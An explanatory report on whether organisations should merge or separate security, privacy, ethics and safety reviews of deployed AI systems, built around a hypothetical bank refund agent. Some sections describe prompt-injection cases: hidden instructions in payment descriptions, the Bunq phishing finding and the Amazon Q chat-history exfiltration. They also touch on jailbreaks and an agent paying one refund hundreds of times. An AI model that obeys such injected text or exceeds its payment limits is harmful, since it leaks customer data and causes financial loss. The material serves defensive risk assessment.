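# Integrated versus siloed risk assessment for deployed AI systems

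## What are the separate reviews, and what would merging them mean?

Before an organisation deploys an AI system, its staff usually check it for several kinds of risk, often with separate groups of specialists for security, privacy, ethics and safety. The review is siloed when each group uses its own forms and timetable and reaches its own conclusions. Some organisations have wholly or partly replaced siloed reviews with an integrated assessment, a single process that covers all the kinds of risk and often ends in a single report. Merging the reviews might catch problems that no single group is responsible for, but it might also leave each problem with less expert attention.

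A hypothetical online bank wants to deploy a customer-service agent, a program that runs on a language model, reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and issues refunds without waiting for a member of staff. Each of the four groups would have questions about this system.

### The four reviews

Security reviewers ask what an attacker could do. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks the problem into three elements: an asset worth attacking (the model, its data, its functions), an adversary who means harm, and a vulnerability the adversary can use. The usual method is threat modelling, in which a team works through a representation of the system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces it to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? In *Threat modeling in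 practice*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, the result is a prioritised list of potential vulnerabilities, and the team then mitigates, eliminates, transfers or accepts each one.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard that makes developers and operators responsible for threat analysis and recommends independent testers with relevant technical skills. Testing takes place before deployment and again after a major update, and the threat analysis must be updated to cover new settings. At the bank, a security reviewer would ask whether a customer can hide instructions in a message that make the agent pay a refund the bank does not owe, an attack called prompt injection.

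Privacy reviewers ask what happens to personal data. Their review has the most settled form of the four because data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing. *How do we do a DPIA?*, by Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists seven steps, from deciding whether an assessment is necessary to signing it off. The work should begin early in a project and run alongside development. The project lead involves information security staff, lawyers where relevant, and the data protection officer (DPO), an adviser who must be able to work independently. Managers may overrule the DPO but must record their reasons. If a high risk remains after all the planned measures, the organisation must consult the ICO before going ahead. A substantial change to the processing may mean repeating the assessment.

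The resulting document can be long. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a draft form for consultation in March 2026. This form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), has columns for justifying each item of data, each recipient and each retention period, followed by sections on necessity, proportionality, remaining risk, the DPO's advice and the final decision. The bank's privacy reviewer might ask why the agent needs a customer's whole transaction history to settle a dispute about one payment. The ICO's *Tech futures*, a report on AI agents, gives connecting an agent to databases its task does not require as an example of poor implementation.

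Ethics reviewers ask who might suffer unfair treatment or lose a right. Of the separate reviews, this one varies most in practice. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who build AI in companies. In the earlier studies, fairness testing (checking whether a system produces systematically different outcomes for different social groups) was typically improvised by a motivated developer or prompted by a public incident. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated staff, including engineers, user researchers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, and testing that starts while a team is still defining the problem. The review may produce test results, a completed checklist or a model card (a short standard description of a model). Some companies also have an oversight board. For rights,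 the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. At the bank, an ethics reviewer would ask whether the agent turns down refunds more often when the customer writes in halting English.

Safety reviewers ask what harm the system can do in ordinary use or through malfunction, with no attacker involved. Lin and colleagues propose defining a safe system as one that avoids unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data and conditions of use. One review method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each part of a system can fail and works out what would follow. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, includes it among the methods for AI. It is less clear who should review safety than who should review security or privacy. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala,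 Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at the software company Red Hat, notes that the trust and privacy teams of content platforms have historically had the necessary skills. It adds that a security vulnerability exists from the moment someone writes it into the code, while a safety hazard may emerge years after release. Safety reviews therefore have to continue after launch. The bank's safety reviewer would want to know what stops the agent if it misreads the refund policy and pays the same claim five hundred times overnight.

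The borders between the four reviews are conventions, and authors draw them in different places. Lin and colleagues treat embedded bias as a safety problem, though many companies would assign it to the ethics team. The ICO's list of harms to consider in a DPIA includes discrimination and physical harm.

### Degrees of linkage, and the things an organisation can link

At one extreme, the reviews run in isolation, and a team may never learn what the others concluded. In *Linking SEA with other assessment and planning tools*, a chapter on the environmental assessment of plans and policies, Fischer reports that German local authorities working this way still often produced thorough, high-quality assessments. But the results were not always consistent with one another, and some departments ignored useful data because it came from someone else's area of responsibility.

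In a coordinated review, the teams and their conclusions stay separate, but they share facts, timing or findings at set points. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend this for security and safety, with "distinct yet parallel structures" within one risk management function.

A shared intake form goes somewhat further. The project team describes the system once, and the answers determine how much review it gets and from whom. This first sorting is called triage. Canada's federal government uses such a questionnaire for automated decisions about people. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, with a score that places each system on one of four levels. The specialists may still work as separately as they did before the form was introduced.

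Full integration means replacing the separate reviews with one process. The CSIRO guidance describes a single assessment framework that covers privacy, security, fairness, safety and several other principles, with a risk committee in charge.

The degree of linkage is only half of the description. An organisation can merge the process (forms, meetings, deadlines), the report (the findings and conclusion that reach the decision-maker) or the assessors (the people who examine the system), and it can merge any one of these without the others. Fischer takes this distinction from research on environmental planning. It is useful because all three go by the name "integration". Suppose two banks deploy the same agent, and both announce that they have an integrated risk assessment:

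| | First bank | Second bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | One intake form and one timetable | Four forms, four timetables |
| Report | One report with one overall rating | Four reports, each with its own conclusion |
| Assessors | Four specialist teams, each writing a chapter | One mixed team that does all the work |

Both announcements are true, but the banks have merged entirely different things. At the first bank, a security specialist still attacks the agent, but her warning may be lost in an overall rating of "medium". The second bank keeps a separate document for each kind of risk, but its team may have nobody who knows how to attack a language model. The second bank could therefore learn very little from evidence that the first arrangement works.

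### The case for merging and the case against

Some risks fall under more than one review. Lin and colleagues describe how a security breach can cause a safety failure, and how an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw. If a message with hidden instructions leads the bank's agent to make a payment, the security team is responsible for the message and the safety team for the payment limit, and each may assume that the other has dealt with the problem. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already argued for covering safety and security together in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, noting that the two communities had developed somewhat separately and did not agree on definitions.

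Separate reviews also repeat one another. The EDPB form has one table for security measures and another for threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The ETSI standard covers attacks that extract information about the people in a model's training data. So the bank's engineers would explain the same data flows at least twice, to different colleagues, using different terms.

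Separate reviews may produce conflicting instructions. The ETSI standard requires operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents. A privacy reviewer will want fewer logs and earlier deletion because of data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. A short retention period might satisfy both, but someone has to know about both demands to propose it.

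Assessment fatigue is another reason to merge. Fischer cites a count of eight types of impact assessment in use on local spatial plans in the UK alone, and warns that people who face too many assessments tire of them, which is likely to make the assessments worse. Merging might also help the weaker reviews, since a voluntary assessment gains visibility when it accompanies one that the law requires. For example, an ethics review that the law doesn't require could gain readers if the bank attached it to the DPIA.

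Opponents of merging point out that many separate assessments began as what Fischer calls advocate tools, meant to raise the standing of a concern that decision-makers tended to neglect. If that concern has to compete inside a general assessment, it may be neglected again. Among the four AI reviews, ethics looks the most exposed to this. More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues read mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other development work, and many studies describe the teams as severely understaffed. When such a team has to agree a joint text with a large security department and a product manager who has a launch date, its objections will probably be the ones that give way. Fischer also argues that in round-table planning assessments, more powerful participants can steer the result, and outsiders may see less of how it was reached than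 they would if separate assessments went to an independent evaluator.

Critics also expect shallower work, because an assessment that has to cover everything encourages box-ticking. But Deng and colleagues report that time pressure often keeps bias evaluation superficial even in companies with dedicated staff, so separate reviews don't guarantee depth either. Differences in expertise support the objection better. Sidhpurwala and colleagues place safety problems at the intersection of computer science, philosophy and cognitive science, while security work requires cryptography, network security and adversarial machine learning, and few people are good at all of these.

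The last worry is that merging the reviews could weaken the DPO's independence. Under the ICO's guidance, the organisation must not give a DPO duties that conflict with independent advice, and the file records when managers went against that advice. If the DPO instead writes an agreed conclusion with five others, the disagreement may go unrecorded.

In much of this dispute, the two sides are talking about merging different things. Gaps, duplication and contradictory instructions arise because teams do not share facts or timing, and a merged process could fix much of that while keeping every specialist. The objections are strongest when an organisation merges the report, which lets one concern offset another, or the assessors, which means fewer experts look. Coordination is therefore an attractive compromise, and Fischer thinks it is likely to be preferable where the parties are unequal in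 power, but it leaves the decision-maker to weigh four separate conclusions alone. Fischer quotes one advocate of integration, Nielsson, who had never met an official who preferred a purely environmental assessment to one that also covered social and economic issues. Fischer replies that what officials like is a separate matter from what influences them.

### Three tests of a review

Three tests follow from that reply. The first is whether a review has a higher detection rate, which is the share of real, serious problems that it finds. Measuring this rate requires some independent knowledge of what there was to find, such as faults that researchers planted beforehand or incidents that came to light afterwards. A longer list of concerns does not prove better detection, since the extra entries may be trivial or wrong.

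A review can also be judged by whether it changes decisions, which researchers on impact assessment call substantive effectiveness. At the bank, this would mean a lower refund limit, narrower access to accounts or a postponed launch. A DPIA can pass one test and fail the other if it identifies a risk correctly but records that the organisation accepts it. Accepting the risk may be the right choice, but the finding then changes nothing about the system.

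The remaining test is how much money and staff time a review takes and how much delay it causes. Fischer contrasts two Dutch procedures. The e-test, a flexible and more integrated check on proposed laws, was highly popular with decision-makers but largely ineffective in changing their decisions. The formal environmental impact assessment was unpopular, partly because it took time and money, but rather effective. The contrast shows that satisfied users and a light burden are poor evidence of influence, but it can't show that integration made the e-test weak, because the procedures also differed in formality and in the kind of decision they served.

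Research on AI practice contains far more opinion than measurement. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal which reviews practitioners find burdensome and whether they believe a review changed a product, but they cannot establish what share of faults a review detects, because interviewees do not know about the faults nobody found.

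## Which risks do separate reviews miss?

Separate reviews could miss serious risks in three ways. A failure may begin in one team's area and cause harm in another's. One team's remedy may create a new risk for a different team. Or each team may assume that someone else has checked how the parts of the system fit together. Any of these could happen at the bank, and incidents at Bunq, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 show what such failures look like.

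### Failures that begin in one area and end in another

The bank's agent reads the short description attached to each payment because customers often ask what a payment was for. The sender, who may be a stranger, writes this description. The language model receives it alongside its real instructions and may fail to tell them apart. If the description contains an instruction and the agent follows it, the agent could send a customer's account details outside the bank. A security weakness would then cause a privacy harm. This attack is an indirect form of prompt injection because the instruction comes from material the agent retrieves, not from the person using it.

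Both teams could do their work properly and still miss this. The privacy reviewer checks the account data the agent can read and finds a legitimate purpose for each item. The security reviewer tests the customer's login and the database permissions and finds no way for an outsider to get in. Both conclusions are correct, since the agent has permission to read the data and the outsider never logs in. To see the problem, someone has to know both that the agent reads strangers' text and what it can disclose afterwards.

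Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Rehberger in which injected text led Amazon's business assistant, Q, to produce links that would send the user's chat history to an attacker if the user clicked them.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a weakness at a real bank much like the hypothetical one. The security company Blue41 tested the assistant in the app of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. It found that text attached to a two-cent transfer could make the assistant deliver phishing messages (fraudulent messages that appear to come from a trusted sender) when a customer asked a routine question about recent transactions. Blue41 does not present this as an attack on real customers. It also sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicising the case. The finding supports the idea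 that failures cross domains, but it is weaker support for merging reviews, because security specialists found the problem by following the text through to its effect on the customer.

### Remedies that create new risks

The conflict between security logs and data minimisation is greater for an agent that talks to customers. Qi and colleagues point out that its conversations contain a lot of sensitive information. An outside company running the AI service may also be able to read all the records. If the security team decides to keep these records after the privacy team has signed off the DPIA, the approved DPIA no longer describes the system the bank is running.

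Fairness testing leads to a similar conflict. To learn whether the agent refuses refunds more often to some groups, the ethics team has to know, or estimate, which customers belong to which group. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, includes disability, health status, religion, language and ethnic origin among the characteristics that a risk assessment should cover. The privacy team will have tried to keep the agent from accessing most of these. The bank needs this data to run the test directly, but the data would do real damage if it leaked. Even where the law permits using it, the teams have to agree on how much to collect, who may see it and when to delete it.

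Conflicts between risks also arise within a single model. Suppose the bank trains a classifier to flag suspicious refund claims, and the security team hardens it with adversarial training, which uses inputs deliberately altered to fool the model. This can make it easier for an outsider to work out whether a particular customer's record was in the training data, and can worsen the classifier's treatment of some groups. The security test would show an improvement, but the earlier privacy and fairness results would be out of date, and the people responsible for them might not know that the model had changed.

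In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed published findings of this kind across security, privacy and fairness. They conjecture that overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely, and memorisation of individual records explain most of these findings. A defence that changes either one also changes the model's exposure to any attack that exploits it. They used this idea to predict two unexamined interactions, and their experiments supported both predictions. Some defences also reduce other risks. According to *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for measuring these effects, there is still no comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind them. For now, the safe course for the bank is to rerun the privacy and fairness tests after each security change to the model.

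Johnson and Kelly (2019) write in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that siloed teams in safety-critical engineering discover such conflicts late, when changing the design costs more. They add that some conflicts have no neat compromise. A safety certifier wants a transparent argument for why the system is safe, but the same document would show an attacker where the system is weak. If the bank's safety team writes down exactly when the refund limit does and does not apply, the document would be useful to both an auditor and a fraudster.

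### Connections that nobody checks

When the agent approves a refund, it sends a request to the bank's payment system. The agent's developers may assume that the payment system checks whether the account belongs to the person claiming the refund. The payment team may assume that the agent has already checked, because a member of staff always used to. Each component then passes its own tests, but no one checks who owns the account.

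Something similar happened at Instagram, where Meta discovered on 31 May 2026 that outsiders had used an AI-assisted account recovery tool to reset other people's passwords. Meta wrote in its breach letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from properly verifying the email address for the reset link. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* list 20,225 people affected. That may be too high, since SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* explains that the rightful owners may have opened some of the accounts Meta counted.

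Microsoft had a different kind of failure between components. Its assistant Copilot Chat summarised emails with a confidential label that should have prevented it from using them. Microsoft identified the bug on 21 January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. In a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, the company said that its access controls had remained intact and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. A reviewer who tested only for unauthorised access could therefore have missed the fault, which was in how the assistant handled labelled emails in the Draft and Sent folders.

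These explanations describe the faults, not the earlier reviews, so they are not evidence that Bunq, Meta or Microsoft worked in silos. Microsoft considers several kinds of risk together for at least some products. Its *Principles and approach* describes how the developers of a Copilot web-browsing feature mapped prompt injection and privacy risks and tested realistic attacks before a preview release. This example doesn't establish whether Copilot Chat went through anything similar. An integrated review could have missed the same bugs, and bugs can enter the code after a review ends.

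A broader view of the problem comes from Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of the literature on audits that look beyond the model to the way a system's parts work together. They searched six databases in November 2024, added 77 documents from their own collection and screened 4,259 in all, including 1,443 duplicates. Only 58 met their criteria. They sorted the places where connections fail into three types:

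| Type of connection | Example in a hospital | Equivalent at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | Patient records reach a diagnostic model in the wrong format | Account data reaches the agent with fields missing |
| Between a system and its surroundings | Doctors work the model's advice into their triage of patients | Staff handle the refunds that the agent passes on to them |
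| Between AI systems | One model's summaries feed another model's risk predictions | The agent's case notes feed a fraud model |

Davis and colleagues selected these documents because they dealt with connections, yet most concentrated on other qualities. The audits assessed 33 qualities, and 69.0% of the documents covered technical performance. Only 10.3% covered compatibility (whether the links between parts work in alignment), 8.6% covered completeness (whether a process has all the parts it needs), and 6.9% covered oversight (whether it is clear who has the authority to decide). Some audits measured the model alone and presented the result as a finding about the whole system.

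Responsibility was just as unclear. Nearly two-thirds of the documents described joint audits, with an average of three different auditor roles per document, but they usually did not specify who led the work or answered for the result. This weakens the case for merging reviews, because putting four specialists in one process does not make any of them responsible for the link between the agent and the payment system. Only about a quarter of the documents described outside vendors taking part, and audits of general-purpose models tended to examine the supplier's model and the customer's application separately. A bank that buys its language model from another company would have this gap however it organised its own reviewers.

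The figures reflect what researchers write about audits. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and Davis and colleagues did not judge whether any audit achieved its aims. Experience with audits of system integration does not guarantee success either. Aerospace has had dedicated integration audits since the 1960s, but two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft still crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. According to Davis and colleagues, the crashes happened partly because Boeing had updated and deployed control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft, and because pilots lacked training in countering the resulting errors.

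### The case against a single method

A single method covering everything might catch risks that separate reviews miss. The main objection is that safety reviewers see harm as the result of accidents, while security reviewers see it as the work of adversaries.

Qi and colleagues explain why this changes the analysis. Accidental faults are fairly stable once someone has identified them, so a large enough record of past failures gives reasonable estimates of probability. Attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point, so past frequency is a poor guide and security reviewers prefer to plan for the worst case. The two aims also differ mathematically. If *L(d, x)* is the loss when design *d* meets situation *x*, then:

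- a safety engineer looks for the design that minimises the average of *L(d, x)* over the situations the system is likely to meet;
- a security engineer looks for the design that minimises the largest *L(d, x)* that an attacker could bring about.

Suppose one in a million messages to the bank happens to contain wording that makes the agent pay a false refund of £200, and the bank receives a million messages a month. Accidents would cost it about £200 a month, which it might reasonably accept. An attacker who discovered the wording could use it every time, and 10,000 such messages would cost £2 million. If a joint form has only one box for "likelihood", reviewers have no good answer to enter. The accident rate would understate the risk of an attack, but reviewers who assume an attacker behind every fault will spend money on trivial ones.

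A shared method can also lead reviewers to misjudge remedies. In security research, a single successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence. By that standard, a filter fails if a determined person can get around it, even though it may still stop most accidental harm. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation with a strong security bias might neglect such cheap protections, while one with a strong safety bias might overlook attackers. They illustrate the second tendency with word counts, a crude measure, from a 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on a language model. In that report, "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI.

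The two groups even define failure differently. Reviewers sometimes dismiss jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) because the resulting answers are too naive to be dangerous. That is a sensible safety judgement about today's harm, but to a security researcher, a safeguard that anyone can break is a failure in itself, and one that will matter more as models improve. If the bank treated security as part of safety, it would probably miss that warning.

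Khlaaf makes a related criticism of borrowed techniques. Threat modelling is meant to protect a system from its surroundings, so it is unsuited to measuring the harm the system does to them. Failure mode and effects analysis comes from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates, so it is a poor fit for software, whose faults are systematic and remain until someone changes the design. Security specialists Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) take a similar view in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, where they hold that safety and security need different "assessment semantics", meaning different rules for what a result means.

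The history of medical device regulation gives some support for keeping security distinct. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for device safety, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. This shows that a general process can leave out a concern nobody has named, although it doesn't show that the concern needs a separate team.

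### Joint analysis or an exchange of results

Supporters of joint analysis reply that attackers do not keep to the boundaries between professions. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who gets past a model's content filters and steals training data in the same operation. It proposes a single catalogue of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 25 categories of harmful content. In the report's own comparison with other schemes, only Cisco's covers every dimension in full, a result one would expect from a vendor's comparison. The catalogue gives teams a common vocabulary, but it does not easily accommodate an agent that misreads a policy and repeats a refund five hundred times, since that fault involves neither an attacker nor harmful content.

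Engineers of cars and industrial plants have worked on joint methods for longer. Johnson and Kelly reviewed several of them:

| Method | How it combines safety and security | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | Adds security to an established analysis of how a system's controls can lead to harm | In a case study on cars, it worked best at the concept stage and was insufficient on its own |
| SAHARA | Brings both groups of specialists into one structured brainstorm | Takes a lot of time and assumes that everyone in the room is competent |
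| Fault and attack trees | Traces how accidents and attacks can combine to cause a failure | Models dependence between events poorly, so it can misidentify attack paths |

These methods can find problems that separate teams would miss. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes an approach by Pereira and colleagues that compares safety and security constraints in pairs and automatically detects conflicts between them. At the bank, this might reveal that the safety team wants the agent to explain every refusal while the security team wants it to keep its fraud rules secret. But Johnson and Kelly found no joint method in wide use by 2019. They blame the way real projects work, since security teams are often too small to attend every meeting and major security patches may arrive faster than anyone can repeat the whole analysis.

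One alternative is "independent co-assurance", a form of coordinated review. Safety and security teams keep their own experts, methods and pace, but record their claims and supporting evidence in a common structure. They link related entries, such as a vulnerability and the hazard it could trigger, so that a change to one prompts an update to the other. The teams also agree on when they must exchange information during the project and on limits to what they share, since some documents would be useful to an attacker. For example, if a bank's security team found that payment descriptions could influence its AI agent, the privacy team would reconsider which data the agent may retrieve, and the safety team would reconsider the agent's refund limit.

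Johnson and Kelly describe benefits that they expect but have not measured. A later paper, *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020), assumes that engineers designed the system with formal models and states that the exchange points need more work if they did not. Most agents built on a commercial language model were probably designed without formal models.

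The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because serious proposals for joint analysis still distinguish safety from security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), on the Chinese word that covers both, discusses the engineers' slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe". The slogan means that a security flaw can defeat an argument for safety, and an assessor who treats the two as the same thing cannot express that relation. Khlaaf would place threat modelling inside a larger safety assessment and divide the work among people from policy, safety, security, engineering and law.

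Exchanging results works well for conflicts between remedies and for failures whose path someone has already noticed. It works less well for connections nobody has noticed, because no team's file records the missing check, so nothing prompts an update. A joint session has a better chance of finding the missing check, provided the people who run the neighbouring components attend. The bank could hold one early on to list every point where the agent receives text, reads data or triggers a payment, and to name a person to check each one. The specialists could then return to their own methods.

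## How does a single triage work, and how can it miss serious cases?

A joint session on the bank's agent takes several specialists away from other work, so a bank with hundreds of AI projects cannot hold one for each. A single triage, based on one form per project, is used to select the systems that seem to need their attention. But if a team's answers make a dangerous system look harmless, specialists may never review it.

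### From inventory to release

The procedure starts with an inventory, because nobody can triage a system they don't know about. Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. The entries cover each system's users, capabilities, data sources and developer, but include little about the judgement and training that staff need to operate it. That is a serious gap for triage, because the bank's reviewers could not learn from an entry such as "drafts replies to customers" that staff had stopped reading the drafts before sending them.

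The project team then completes an intake questionnaire. One of the best documented is the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments must complete for automated decision systems. It has grown since Irigoyen and colleagues described it, and the current version has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questions, worded in full in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), touch on all four kinds of review. Among other things, teams must state whether malicious actors might exploit the system, whether it uses personal information, how its decisions could affect people's rights, and how reversible those effects would be.

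Screening rules turn the answers into a risk tier. Some companies, including Meta, automate part of this sorting. The rules may form a decision tree, like the one Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built for the EU AI Act in *Self-Service or Not?*. Users answer questions about whether the Act covers the system and whether the system involves a prohibited practice, belongs to a high-risk use or has transparency duties. In two rounds of tests, 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff tried the tool. They struggled with the legal definitions and the scope of the Act, though clear explanations and examples helped. Mistakes about scope are especially serious because a team that wrongly places its system outside the Act will conclude that it has no duties under it.

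Triage rules don't always settle a case. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) applied universities' published AI policies to 75 cases and found 55 indeterminate, including all 25 in which AI acted autonomously in a person's place. If company rules have similar gaps, they will fail on the systems that most need review. A sensible default is to send any unsettled case to a specialist.

The tier determines how much review a system gets, and particular answers can determine who reviews it. At the bank, a "yes" to personal data would bring in the privacy team, and a "yes" to making payments would bring in security and safety. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose dividing a common list of risk factors among security staff, data scientists and lawyers in a similar way. Someone must also be responsible for the cut-off points. *Contestable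 Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which deals with human review of AI-written data descriptions, recommends that the threshold for choosing a review path have a named owner and be included in every record it affects.

The reviewers then set conditions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) assigns controls to three risk tiers. Low-risk agents need documentation and audit logs, medium-risk agents also need measures such as a kill switch (a way to stop the agent immediately), and high-risk agents need measures such as third-party validation.

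Conditions can also depend on the number of users. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes how Duke's health system approved reusable AI tasks for searching patient records. A clinician could use a task alone if they checked the output every time. A trial with up to about five users required a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patient cases. Tasks released more widely also had ongoing automated checks. Nobody had independently validated these thresholds, and five cases is a small test, because a task that fails for one patient in ten would get through all five without an error 59% of the time.

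Before release, a named person confirms that the team has met the conditions and signs off. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers describe the system they built.

The bank should reopen the case when it changes the language model, gives the agent a new tool or source of data, offers it to new users, or learns of an incident. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a new questionnaire after a significant modification, and says the privacy assessment, security assessment and legal advice may also need updating. A single triage has an advantage here. If the security team hardens a model, the privacy and ethics teams can learn from one change notice that their earlier results may be out of date.

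### How many hazards get through

An example with invented figures shows what triage can gain and lose. A large company launches 2,000 AI systems or major changes a year, and 100 of them carry a serious hazard. Its specialists can examine 300 launches in depth. Triage flags 85% of the hazardous launches and 10% of the rest, and the specialists detect 90% of the hazards that reach them.

| | 100 hazardous launches | 1,900 other launches |
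|---|---|---|
| Triage sends to specialists | 85 | 190 |
| Triage lets through | 15 | 1,710 |
| Specialists find the hazard | 76.5 | – |
| Specialists miss the hazard | 8.5 | – |

The specialists receive 275 launches, which is within their capacity. The company finds 76.5 hazards on average and misses 23.5. Of the missed hazards, 15 never reached a specialist, so the company could not find them by hiring better specialists, but it might with a better questionnaire.

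The alternative is to spread the specialists' time over all 2,000 launches. Each launch would then get 15% of the time that an in-depth review takes. If this thin review detects 40% of hazards, it finds 40, far fewer than triage does. In general, triage followed by in-depth review has a combined detection rate of

*triage rate × specialist rate* = 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765.

A review of everything would therefore have to detect at least 76.5% of hazards to do as well. With specialists at 90%, the thin review does better only if the triage rate falls below 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 44%. Triage has a wide margin in this example, but the margin depends entirely on the assumed rates, which few organisations know for their own reviews.

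In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier recognised 88% of the high-risk scenarios, close to the 85% assumed here, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were. But these scenarios were generated for a test, and the classifier only had to identify a legal category. A product team's incomplete answers about an unfamiliar system are harder to work with. The share of correct flags would also fall below 82% where hazards are rare. In the example, triage wrongly flags just one in ten of the non-hazardous launches, but only 85 of the 275 flagged launches, or 31%, are hazardous.

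False alarms use up the specialists' time. If triage wrongly flagged 15% of the other launches, the specialists would receive 370 cases but have time for only 300. If they reviewed 300 at random, they would find about 62 hazards, even though triage had flagged as many hazards as before. A company that makes its questionnaire more cautious without hiring more reviewers could therefore end up finding fewer hazards.

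Routing mistakes have a similar effect. The 90% rate assumes that each hazard reaches someone who can recognise it. If triage flagged the bank's agent for its personal data and sent it only to the privacy team, the payment hazard might be missed. If a fifth of the 85 flagged hazards went to the wrong specialists, who found none of them, the expected number found would fall from 76.5 to 61.2.

### One wrong answer, several misled reviewers

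Separate reviews give a hazard more than one chance of being noticed. Suppose two checks each detect 60% of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a given hazard with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they detect 84%. This gain disappears if the same wrong answer misleads both. If *c* is the probability that the second check misses a hazard that the first has missed, the combined detection rate is 1 − 0.4*c*:

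| Chance that the second check repeats a miss (*c*) | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|
| 40% (independent mistakes) | 84% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 100% (always the same mistakes) | 60% |

A shared form moves the company toward the lower rows of this table. Before the bank merged its forms, the security form might have included a question about where the agent's input comes from, and the privacy form a question about who supplies each item of data. Either answer could have revealed that strangers write the payment descriptions. The merged form has only one question about this. A developer thinking only of the chat window answers that all text comes from customers, and both teams then start from the same false answer.

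A classroom experiment gives some evidence that forms shape what people notice. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, assigned 38 students to teams, gave each student a role such as product manager, and had each team complete one of three impact assessment forms for an imagined video chatbot. The forms came from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US Chief Information Officers Council. Afterwards, students who used the same form tended to raise the same new concerns. Five students listed stereotyping as a top concern, all of whom had used Microsoft's form. Several users of the US form worried about children, and it was the only form with a question about them.

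The study was small, its participants were students, and nobody measured how many real hazards they missed. The forms did help students think of effects that none of them had listed beforehand, such as job losses. But a form can't help with a hazard it leaves out, and if all four teams use the same form, none of them will be prompted to consider that hazard.

Keeping separate forms also produces more false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 10% of the harmless launches, together they flag 19%, which is 361 false alarms in the example. With the 84 real hazards, the specialists would face 445 cases, well above their limit of 300. If they examined 300 of these at random, they would find about 51 hazards. A single 60% check would send them only 250 cases, and they would find 54. Replacing two 60% checks with one therefore doesn't reduce the number of hazards found at this staffing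 level. If the specialists had time for all 445 cases, they would find about 76 hazards with the two checks, compared with 54 with the single check. The single triage that catches 85% gives a similar result to the two checks with only 275 reviews.

Separate forms are rarely independent, because the same developer often fills in all of them. A better safeguard is to check a few crucial answers against another source. For instance, the bank's access settings show which data the agent can read and which payments it can make, even if the developer's form is wrong.

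### How a severe risk disappears into a total

Many forms score each kind of risk and then combine the scores. If the bank's agent scores 1 for privacy, 1 for ethics, 1 for safety and 9 for security, the average is 3, which looks mild. Using the highest score instead gives 9. Averaging lets a low privacy risk offset a high security risk, but the absence of a privacy problem doesn't make an attack on the payment system less harmful.

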